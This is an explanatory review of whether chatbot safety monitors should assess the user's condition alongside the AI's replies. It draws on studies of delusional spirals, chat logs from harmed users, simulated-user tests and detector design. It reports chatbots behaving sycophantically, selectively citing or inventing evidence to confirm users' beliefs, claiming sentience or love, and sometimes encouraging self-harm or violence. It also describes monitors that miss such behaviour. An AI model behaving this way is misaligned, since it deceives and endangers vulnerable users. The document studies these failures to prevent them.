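# Should safety monitoring of chatbots track the user as well as the AI?

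## What it means to monitor the user as well as the AI

Safety monitoring of a chatbot means checking its conversations for signs of harm, either in tests before release or while people are using it. Most monitoring covers what the AI writes, such as whether a reply encourages self-harm or gives dangerous instructions. Some researchers and companies now want to check the user's messages too, for signs of crisis, growing dependence on the chatbot, or a false belief that keeps getting stronger. The idea is contested, largely because a company would be drawing conclusions about its customers' mental health from their private messages.

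Suppose two people ask a chatbot how long they can go without sleep to finish a project. One is a student with an essay due in the morning. The other has spent the past hour describing racing thoughts and a special mission that the project will complete. The chatbot tells both that a healthy adult can usually get through one night, that concentration will suffer, that coffee and a short nap help, and that driving the next day is a bad idea.

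The student can use that advice, but it is risky for the other person. Racing thoughts, a sense of special purpose and a shrinking need for sleep are typical signs of mania, the elevated phase of bipolar disorder. Sleep loss is a well-recognised trigger of mania, according to the review *Sleep and psychiatric disorders*. Another review, *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, reports that sleep disturbance was the most robust early symptom of mania across 17 studies, with a median prevalence of 77%. It also describes a theory that lost sleep brings on mania, which in turn reduces the need for sleep. The evidence is weaker in studies that follow people over time. The most-cited of these found that lost sleep predicted depressive symptoms over six months, but not mania. The student faces some risk too, since *Is SARS-CoV-2 a Risk Factor of Bipolar Disorder?* describes mania in previously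 healthy people after several days of very short sleep, but one night before a deadline is a much smaller worry.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a similar case. A user who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically says that they are invincible and can drive 24 hours a day. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, conceded that the chatbot might take this as playful and subtly reinforce it by exploring the idea.

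A monitor that reads only the reply, *r*, gives a verdict *f(r)*. Both people received the same text, so *f(r)* is the same for both, whatever *f* is. A more accurate monitor of this kind would not help, and a stricter one would just flag the student as well. The difference between the two people is in their earlier messages, *u*, so only a monitor that computes some *g(u, r)* can tell them apart.

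The example assumes that both people get the same reply, but the chatbot can also use *u* when it answers. A better-trained one would urge the second person to rest, which is roughly what OpenAI promised for an update to its GPT-5 model. So the example proves something about monitors, but it leaves open whether the solution is a better monitor or a better chatbot.

The safety of real chatbot replies, not just invented examples, can depend on the reader. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and finance advice from three leading models and had another model rate its safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a specific profile written by professionals. For highly vulnerable users, the same replies fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For low-vulnerability users, the scores held steady or rose a little, which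 suggests that having a profile did not in itself make the rater harsher. No human experts checked the ratings, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) made the same comparison in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, using real conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, they had enough earlier history to build a profile of the user. About one in four of the conversations that looked low-risk in isolation became high-risk once the rater had the profile, while between 5.6% and 9.9% of the high-risk ones became low-risk. The largest increase in risk was in fitness coaching, which had looked like one of the safest topics. Fasting or heavy lifting is fine for most people but dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a surgical history. The scoring was again done by a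 language model, which rated risk without data on what happened to the users afterwards.

### Three kinds of monitoring

- AI-side monitoring: checking only the AI's outputs for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or confirming a delusion.
- User-side monitoring: inferring something about the user's condition, such as distress or dependence, from what the user writes and how they use the service.
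- Dyadic monitoring: judging the user's condition and the AI's behaviour together, because the same reply can be safe for one person and harmful to another.

An inferred state is any label, score or note that a system produces about the user. It is a guess based on text, not a diagnosis. A vulnerability is a condition or circumstance, such as psychosis, isolation or acute distress, that makes a given reply more likely to cause harm.

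*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most developed AI-side monitors, built by a Microsoft team. It checks chatbot replies for eight behaviours, including claiming to be conscious, claiming emotions, presenting the AI as a substitute for human relationships, and promising to agree with the user unconditionally. The advice about coffee and naps contains none of the eight, so it passes for both people. But the team designed the monitor to gather evidence over many replies. In logs of conversations linked to delusion, a reply showing one of the behaviours was followed by another showing the same behaviour at roughly 3.6 to 7.3 times the base rate.

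Monitoring only the user has the opposite problem, because it ignores how the chatbot responds. It would flag the person with the mission whether the chatbot had recommended coffee or a doctor.

Methods that track both the user and the chatbot exist mostly in research so far. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) labels each message from a simulated user together with the reply from Replika, a companion app. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used separate sets of codes for user messages and chatbot messages, then counted how often one code followed another. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages.

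The line between AI-side and dyadic monitoring is unclear for delusion confirmation, which is a reply that treats a delusional belief as true. Scoring it usually requires reading the user's messages to see what they believe, even if the monitor records nothing about them. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found a failure that is visible only when the user's and the chatbot's messages are read together. The study ran matched conversations with simulated users in distress, with and without a delusion. The chatbots recognised the distress about equally often in both, but they steered users with a delusion towards help less often, by a factor of up to 4.5.

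### How far back the system looks

User-side inference can draw on one message, one conversation, several conversations or a lasting profile. A monitor can't infer anything about either person from the sleep question alone. The whole conversation also includes the racing thoughts and the mission. But if the second person described the mission on Tuesday and asked about sleep in a new chat on Thursday, a monitor that starts afresh with each chat would not connect the warning signs to the question.

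OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a live system with this wider reach. A specially trained model writes "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier conversations, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI distinguishes them from ChatGPT's general long-term memory. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so ChatGPT might not use a summary when answering a question about staying awake.

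Monitoring can go further by keeping a lasting profile of the user. The profile that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella built for their study contained every lasting fact a user had revealed that was relevant to health, including chronic conditions, mental state, family situation and finances. They argue that chatbots should run safety checks against such profiles, and acknowledge that this means reading and keeping more personal information. To limit the harm, they suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control.

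### What the system looks for

The proposals cover three conditions, which develop at different speeds. An acute crisis, such as suicidal intent or a plan to hurt someone, can develop within a single conversation. People often state it in plain words, but they also use euphemisms and write fiction. Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message that their software had labelled as suicidal and confirmed 69 of 81. For violent thoughts, they confirmed only 82 of 133.

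Dependence is reliance on the chatbot that displaces relationships, obligations or the user's own judgement. It builds slowly and may not show in any single message. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't establish whether heavy use led to the poor outcomes or the reverse. A monitor that reads only text would miss how much a person uses the chatbot. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, makes a similar point from a clinical perspective, that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people can all begin without any overtly unsafe text.

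An escalating belief is a false or ungrounded belief that grows stronger or wider over one or more conversations, typically over days or weeks. It is visible in the text, but each step can pass for philosophy, a hobby or a story. One person in the logs began by generating fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. Many researchers suspect that sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, contributes to such beliefs. Moore and colleagues found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbot messages they studied, but they had no comparison group of unharmed users, so the figure can't show that sycophancy caused the beliefs.

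The categories overlap, because the person with the mission has an escalating belief that could lead to an acute crisis. Text is also limited evidence for any of them. Two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind, and Morrin notes that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

### How detection works, in outline

Most detection is done with two kinds of software, classifiers and language models used as judges. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that developers train on labelled examples to sort text into categories. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs one that looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm, including fictional ones, and triggers a banner pointing to human support. A judge is a general-purpose language model that developers give written instructions, such as a 7-point safety scale, to apply to a conversation.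 It needs no training data and handles unusual wording, but it costs much more per message. Akpinar and colleagues combine the two, using a cheap classifier to pick out suspicious replies and a judge to confirm them. On a broad sample of chats, this cut calls to the judge by 97.1%.

Neither a judge's ratings nor a clinician's can be treated as the truth. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.49 between a judge's ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour and those of 27 clinicians. The correlation between two clinicians rating the same exchange was 0.41.

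Two numbers describe how well a detector does. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves alone:

sensitivity = flagged cases ÷ all cases

specificity = unflagged non-cases ÷ all non-cases

A detector that screens 100 people in crisis and flags 80 of them has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also screens 1,000 people who are not in crisis and leaves 950 alone, its specificity is 95%, but it has flagged 50 people by mistake. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more people in crisis but also flags more people who are not, which matters a lot when people in crisis are a small share of users.

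### Four positions

One camp wants to fix the AI without profiling the user. Akpinar and colleagues argue for monitoring replies because the AI's behaviour is the part developers control, and because harm depends on circumstances a monitor can't observe. They add that nobody should use their detections to judge individual users. Training the chatbot also fits this position, since a model can respond to distress without any system recording a label. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. Critics can point to the sleep case to argue that when training fails, a monitor that checks only replies may find nothing to flag.

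Another option is to put simulated vulnerable users into tests but keep real ones out of monitors. Weilnhammer and colleagues had a language model play users with one of five vulnerabilities, including mania with a reduced need for sleep, and one of six aims, such as seeking validation or permission for something risky. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, the same aim could be fairly benign with one vulnerability and dangerous with another. Simulated healthy users with the same aims drew less concerning behaviour. No real person gives up any privacy this way. The price is that the tests measure chatbots in general and, as the team itself stresses, make no predictions about individuals. (They are not opposed to live checks, and suggest classifiers that would catch a bad turn early and soften the reply before the user reads it.)

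Supporters of monitoring both the user and the AI during live conversations think that tests will never cover everyone who uses a chatbot. Moore and colleagues propose flagging worrying conversations and exploring whether crisis responders could join the chat, but warn that false positives remain a problem. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a report on their study from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds that privacy concerns could be an obstacle.

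The remaining position is to monitor only users who opt in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that makes alerts opt-in. Adults can nominate a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Opting in protects users' autonomy, but it may leave out the people who most need help, since someone convinced they have a special mission has little reason to sign up.

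These positions can coexist in one product because monitoring consists of separate steps. A system first detects a possible condition in the user. It may then give the AI an assessment of the user before the AI replies. It may also alert another person, preferably after a trained reviewer has read the flagged conversation. The company may store the inference, and it may or may not have asked for the user's consent before any of this began. For the person with the mission, detection and a changed reply could mean advice to sleep and see a doctor. An alert could mean a message to their sister, and storage could mean a note about possible mania that is still on file next month.

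## Does the harm come from the AI alone or from the pair

The evidence so far suggests that the harm arises from both the chatbot and the user, but that developers can often interrupt the process by changing the chatbot alone. Whether fixing the chatbot is enough depends partly on how the harm arises. If an overly agreeable chatbot can mislead anyone, its developer can work on the agreeableness without considering the user's state of mind. If the harm also requires a certain kind of user, tests and monitors that ignore the user will miss some of it.

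### The feedback loop

Much of the research builds on *Technological folie à deux*, by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026). *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. The group, which includes psychiatrists and AI researchers, thinks something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, without assuming that the chatbot believes anything.

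Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his team went to lunch without him and asks whether they meant to exclude him. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so the chatbot leans towards treating his suspicion as reasonable. The reply is fluent and confident, and he may take it as an outside opinion from a knowledgeable source. He comes back more convinced and states his suspicion more strongly. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far and any stored memories, so his stronger message leads it to support the suspicion more strongly too. Over many turns, he may also come to see the chatbot as a friend and spend less time with people who would challenge his suspicion.

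Dohnány and colleagues expect this to affect many people slightly and some people badly. One reason is that the same reply can shift some people's beliefs further than others'. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence, possibly because they give new information too much weight relative to what they already believed. Another reason is that some people are likely to spend more time with chatbots. Loneliness and isolation are more common among people with psychiatric diagnoses and make long sessions more likely, while someone with social anxiety may prefer a conversation partner that never rejects them. The group also speculates that the disorganised language of psychosis or mania could push a chatbot into odd replies, because that language differs so much from the text used in safety training.

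To test the idea, they ran 300 short conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia, and the chatbots had instructions that ranged from feeding the paranoia to asking open questions. A separate copy of the model rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. A more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (a coefficient of 0.37), and a more paranoid user message predicted a more paranoid reply (0.45), even after accounting for each side's own earlier paranoia.

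The chatbot's drift towards a paranoid user is useful evidence about chatbots. The "user" also drifted towards the chatbot, but this is weak evidence about people because the "user" was a language model too and may have matched the tone of the conversation for the same reason the chatbot did. The researchers call many parts of their account speculative, though two of them report similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

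### A spiral with a perfectly rational user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) replaced the vulnerable user with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who assigns a probability to each possibility and revises it by exactly the amount that new evidence justifies. They wanted to know whether a sycophantic chatbot could still lead this user into a confident false belief.

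In their mathematical model, the user is unsure about a yes-or-no question. The paper's example is whether vaccines are safe, which is the truth in the simulations, or dangerous. She starts at 50% and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds, each with four steps:

1. She states an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
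2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic, and gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it honestly.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

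new odds of danger = old odds of danger × P(report if dangerous) ÷ P(report if safe)

In the basic version she doesn't know that chatbots can be sycophantic, so she takes every report as an honest draw. Evidence of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous (3/5, against 2/5 if they are safe), so each report of danger multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood, or odds of 99 to 1. That takes 12 more reports of danger than of safety, since 1.5¹² is about 130.

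With an honest chatbot, true evidence keeps correcting her, and the chance that reports of danger ever get 12 ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. A fully sycophantic chatbot (π = 1) passes on no independent evidence. If she happens to voice the fear first, she gets a report that supports it. Her confidence in it rises to 60%, so she is more likely to voice it again and get another supporting report. In about half of these simulated conversations, she became convinced of the falsehood. In the rest, she became just as convinced of the truth, also without independent evidence.

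They simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and found significantly more spirals than with an honest chatbot, even at a level of π = 0.1. As a rough guide to real values, they cite a measurement of 50–70% sycophancy in leading models. A chatbot that made up reports at random, regardless of the user's beliefs, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level. So part of the harm comes from the feedback loop between the user and the chatbot, in addition to the false reports themselves.

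Two remedies helped but didn't solve the problem. The first was to prevent the chatbot from inventing facts while still letting it choose which ones to mention. When the user voices the false opinion, this chatbot can find a true fact that supports that opinion unless both pieces of evidence point the other way. It can therefore supply a supporting fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an honest chatbot. Spirals became rarer, but they were still more common when the chatbot was more sycophantic.

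The other remedy was to warn the user, who then knew how a sycophantic chatbot behaves and worked out from the replies how sycophantic this one was. She spiralled much less often, though still more than with an honest chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became easy to spot. With both remedies combined, she still spiralled more often than with an honest chatbot from π = 0.2 upwards. A warned user did worse with the truthful flatterer than with the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

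Chandra and colleagues conclude that developers should tackle sycophancy directly. Their model gives good support for fixing the AI first, because setting π to zero removes the extra risk without anyone having to know who the user is. It also shows a gap in monitoring only the AI. Every reply from the truthful flatterer would pass a fact-check, and a monitor could detect the bias only by comparing the replies with the opinions the user has voiced. The monitor would have to read the user's messages, but it wouldn't have to infer the user's state.

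In the basic version, however, the paper's ideal reasoner reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and in every version she has no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult. Someone who ignored the chatbot would do better than she does, though the paper treats her as an upper limit on how well people could resist.

Her even starting odds matter too. The paper describes a real case in which an accountant came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, an idea most people would consider almost impossible. In the model, someone who starts at 1% needs 23 more reports for the falsehood than against it, while someone who starts at 50% but gives every report double weight needs only 6. A person with the tendencies that Dohnány and colleagues describe would therefore spiral much faster, though people in this model can spiral without being vulnerable.

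### Logs from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people, whom they found through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Some had already told their stories to journalists. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. About half of the participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. The team left out logs without signs of delusion, so the sample can't show how common delusional conversations are.

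The team wrote 28 codes, 18 for chatbot messages and 10 for user messages. The chatbot codes include giving the user's ideas grand significance, dismissing evidence against them, claiming to be sentient, and encouraging or discouraging harm. The user codes include endorsing a delusion, treating the chatbot as a person, expressing isolation, and having suicidal or violent thoughts. A language model applied the codes, and its agreement with the researchers was moderate.

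After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, claims of sentience were 2.3 times more likely. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. The longer conversations fit the feedback account, but they would also fit users who were already absorbed and would have kept talking anyway.

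The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. After the 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, it acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After the 82 messages expressing violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. It encouraged violence in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart and a summary on Moore and colleagues' website, but one passage in the results gives 17%.

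An AI-side monitor would catch many of these failures. A chatbot that claims to love the user or encourages an attack has failed regardless of who the user is. Omissions are harder to catch, because a reply that fails to discourage self-harm may look ordinary unless the monitor also reads the message it answers. This is a point in favour of dyadic monitoring.

### Measuring who influences whom

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the chatbots made anyone worse. People have long worked radio and television into their delusions, and chatbots might likewise supply the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, using logs from 19 users in the same research programme. Their statistical model separates four routes of influence, since the chatbot and the user can each affect the other's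 later messages and their own.

In the model, every message that endorses a delusion gives later messages a push in the same direction, and the push fades with each turn. For a user's message, the equation is

log-odds of endorsing a delusion = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the user's baseline, z₁ is the faded total of the chatbot's earlier pushes and z₂ is the faded total of the user's own. The β values set how strongly each total counts. A second equation of the same form covers the chatbot's messages. Since pushes add up, frequent delusional messages can keep the total high even if each one fades quickly.

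| Route | Strength at first (β) | Turns until half has faded | Average influence over the logs (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it fitted the logs much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom). This is evidence that the chatbots did more than echo their users. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded so quickly that the chatbot's influence on the user was larger after about two turns.

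The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest overall. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier messages had raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold. The same was true of only 2.8% of user messages. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel because it keeps a delusion going after the user starts it.

This complicates the advice to fix sycophancy first. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model has no memory of its earlier replies, so it can't stay consistent with them. A real chatbot could stop flattering the user and still continue a story it helped write 50 messages earlier. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply, as well as whether it avoids one. Improving its ability to recover would still be a change to the AI.

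In the model, one kind of message helps to predict another, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. Something outside the chat, such as a worsening manic episode, could affect both the user's and the chatbot's messages, and part of the chatbot's apparent influence on its own later messages may just reflect long stretches on one topic. The researchers also judged that about a third of the user messages the software marked as delusional were false positives. The software read the three preceding messages when labelling each one, so the chatbot's words could have affected how it labelled the user's. The team warns against using the method for diagnosis, triage or automated enforcement.

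### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and MIT studied dependence in a randomised trial of 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups. Participants were to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

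Loneliness at the start was the best predictor of loneliness at the end, as expected over four weeks. Its coefficient was 0.88, so two people who began a point apart on the four-point scale ended 0.88 points apart on average, other things being equal. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end (coefficient 0.03), had less contact with people (−0.05) and showed more dependence (0.10). The coefficients for time and starting loneliness can't be compared directly because their units differ.

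Participants chose how long to talk, and the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely. The average participant used it for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, far less than some people in the chat logs, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

The random assignment does allow causal claims about the chatbot's design, and those effects were small. With time held constant, people who used a voice version finished about 0.1 points lower on the five-point dependence scale than people who used text. Some effects varied with the user. The engaging voice lowered dependence more among people who had earlier scored high on dependence, while non-personal conversations raised problematic use among people who already had more of it. This is modest evidence that the harm depends on both the chatbot and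 the user. But Fang and colleagues made many comparisons, and they first measured dependence after a week of use, when the chatbot might already have had an effect.

The most predictive information is the hardest for a monitor to get. A company can easily log minutes of use, but to learn how lonely someone was at the start, it would have to ask them or infer it from their private messages.

### Putting the user into the test

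Researchers can also study the pair with imagined users. Kempermann and colleagues found lower safety scores for highly vulnerable users, 3 out of 7 instead of 5. One objection is that real people would mention their circumstances when they asked for advice. The team therefore wrote new versions of its health and finance questions that disclosed one, three or five facts about the user, such as income or debts. Some versions used the facts professionals thought most relevant to safety, and others used the facts people said they were most likely to share, though the two lists overlapped heavily.

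When the question included more facts about the user, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a rater who knew nothing about them. A test that reads only what users choose to mention would therefore miss part of the risk, and a live monitor probably would too.

Weilnhammer and colleagues built a larger test, partly to look for the feedback loops that Dohnány's group had described. (Three people worked on both papers.) They call the pattern a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which support that would be harmless for most people strengthens the mechanism behind a particular person's illness. For example, reassurance can keep an obsessive worry going. The researchers instructed their simulated users to draw out unsafe replies, and ended each conversation after ten turns or when the chatbot failed. The failure rates are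 therefore higher than ordinary use would produce, but the comparisons between users are still informative.

Simulated users with psychosis or mania drew the most concerning behaviour from the chatbots, and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder drew the least. The kind of harm also differed, with conversations about depression or insecure attachment showing more dependence and avoidance. But the user's influence depended on the chatbot, and a vulnerable user seems to add much less risk when the chatbot is good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved very differently from one profile to another, and Grok 4 behaved badly with most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed close to the lowest possible score for concerning behaviour with every profile, without any separate assessment of the user.

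The team also ran an experiment that would be unethical with real patients. They found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. Making the user's message calmer also improved the reply that followed. The user's messages and the chatbot's own replies therefore both had a causal effect on what the chatbot did next, at least in simulation, and changing one reply was enough to weaken the loop.

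*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real users instead of simulated ones. The researchers took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had been harmed, had other models reply to a user message in each, and scored the replies for 16 behaviours from the earlier study. The rate of delusional content, such as confirming a delusion or claiming sentience, was 86.2% in the original replies. But the researchers had picked those stretches because they were bad, and the rate was 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again. The fairer comparison for GPT-5.4, which scored 15.6%, is therefore with 50.3%.

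No model avoided all the behaviours, and newer or larger ones weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 sent relationship-building messages at twice the rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer histories also made the models' behaviour worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

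Tests like these can replace live monitoring for some purposes. A developer can use them to choose which model to release and to find out which users a model serves poorly and where its replies start to go wrong.

But these tests leave out much of what happens in a real spiral. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models without the memory features and extra safeguards of consumer products, and ten turns is short compared with the conversations in the logs. In *DelusionEval*, the user's messages are fixed, so a better reply can't change what the person writes next. All three tests score text, so they can't measure whether anyone slept, saw a doctor or got better. Even if a company knows its model mishandles three in ten suicidal messages from a test set, it still has to read live conversations, or have software read them, to find out when that is happening.

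## How a system infers the user's condition from a conversation

Software that monitors users takes in the text of a conversation and sometimes usage data, scores each message or exchange, combines the scores over time, and raises an alert when the result crosses a threshold. Researchers have tested parts of this process, but mostly on conversations that language models wrote, so the published error rates may not hold for real users.

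### From a message to an alert

A system can infer the user's condition from as little as one message. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) sorts each user message separately into one of six kinds of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm, acute anxiety, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking) or "no crisis". A system can also use the chatbot's replies, earlier conversations, and usage data such as each session's length and time of day.

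A classifier or a judge then gives the text a category, a severity level or a probability. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) presents a crisis filter and 1,800 simulated messages for testing it. Half the messages describe a crisis, and the rest are ordinary health questions about things like appointments, insurance and test results. About half of all the messages contain spelling or grammar mistakes. Two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on which messages described a crisis (a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement). That makes the labels reliable, but it also suggests the cases were easy, because the ordinary questions are so different from the crisis messages.

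The next step is to combine the scores. The simplest method is to flag a conversation if any message scores high enough, but one high score can be a fluke, so Akpinar and colleagues look for replies that show several risky behaviours at once, or the same one repeatedly. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) describes a detector that first learns from harmful and safe dialogues which emotional features mark a harmful one. During a live chat, it measures how directly the chatbot's replies are moving toward those features and, separately, how intense the features already are. The second measure can catch a conversation that is stuck in a bad state but no longer getting worse.

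### Why one message misses slow change

Morrin argues that safety tests should assess the whole conversation. Most tests grade a single reply, often the last one in a short script, so they can't show when a risky pattern began or how it grew. Signs of a relationship between the user and the chatbot, for example, usually appear after the second turn and then snowball. Morrin compares grading only the end point to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice.

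*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 12-turn scripts in which the user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, begins to see patterns, becomes fixed on a belief and cut off from other views, and finally asks for help acting on it. Each script has an explicit version and an implicit one, in which the later messages seem plausible and harmless. A detector that reads only the final request in the implicit version may find nothing wrong, because the worrying signs are in the earlier turns.

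Morrin recommends tracking how certain the user sounds from turn to turn, whether the chatbot repairs contradictions when someone challenges them, and how many turns pass before the first high-risk sign. Even with these measures, a transcript can't show what state the person is in. Researchers would also need to ask people after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strongly they want to continue, and later find out how they slept. Without such data, researchers can only measure a detector's accuracy by how often it agrees with other readers of the same text.

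### A worked example

The following conversation and its scores are illustrative. A detector gives each user message a score *u*, where 0 means no sign of a problem, 1 a possible sign and 2 a clear sign. It gives each reply a score *a*, where 0 is safe, 1 is mildly validating and 2 is plainly harmful. It also keeps a running risk

r(t) = 0.8 r(t−1) + u(t) a(t)

which starts at zero. Each turn keeps 80% of the previous risk and adds the product of the two new scores.

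| Turn | User | Chatbot | u | a | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for help with a project | Gives a plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Has ideas coming unusually fast | Calls it a gift | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Sees a pattern in some coincidences | Agrees that it is striking | 1 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 4 | Has stopped telling friends | Suggests they may not understand | 1 | 1 | 2.44 |
| 5 | Has barely slept for two nights | Praises the dedication | 1 | 1 | 2.95 |
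| 6 | Announces a mission only they can fulfil | Offers to help plan it | 2 | 1 | 4.36 |

Suppose the user-only rule fires when *u* reaches 2, the AI-only rule when *a* reaches 2, and the joint rule when *r* reaches 2.5. The joint rule fires at turn 5 and the user-only rule at turn 6. The AI-only rule never fires, because no single reply is bad enough to bring *a* to 2.

The joint rule is faster here because it keeps a running total across turns. A running total of *u* alone would also have crossed 2.5 at turn 5. Multiplying by *a* matters when the chatbot responds well. If the chatbot had urged the user to sleep and call a friend at every turn, *r* would have stayed at zero.

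The user-only rule raises a false alarm when a novelist pastes in a chapter with a suicidal narrator. The detector scores the message 2, which triggers the rule, although the chatbot has only given sensible comments on the prose (*a* = 0). The AI-only rule also raises false alarms, such as when someone asks the chatbot to play a robot in love with its inventor. The reply may score 2 for claiming feelings, even though the user shows no sign of a problem.

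The joint rule flags neither of these cases, but it would also miss someone who says plainly that they want to die and gets a good reply. Their *u* is 2 and their *a* is 0, so the product is zero. This is a serious failure if the alert is meant to bring in a human. The novelist has the same scores, so no rule based on these two numbers can flag the person in danger without also flagging the novelist. A designer could add a separate alert for any statement of suicidal intent, but this would cause more false alarms from fiction.

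With a factor of 0.8, the memory also loses half of any risk in about three turns. If the user and the chatbot both scored 1 on every third turn and 0 in between, *r* would never rise above 2.05. A factor closer to 1 would catch such a slow drift, but it would also let small scoring errors build up in long, harmless conversations.

### Screening for attachment

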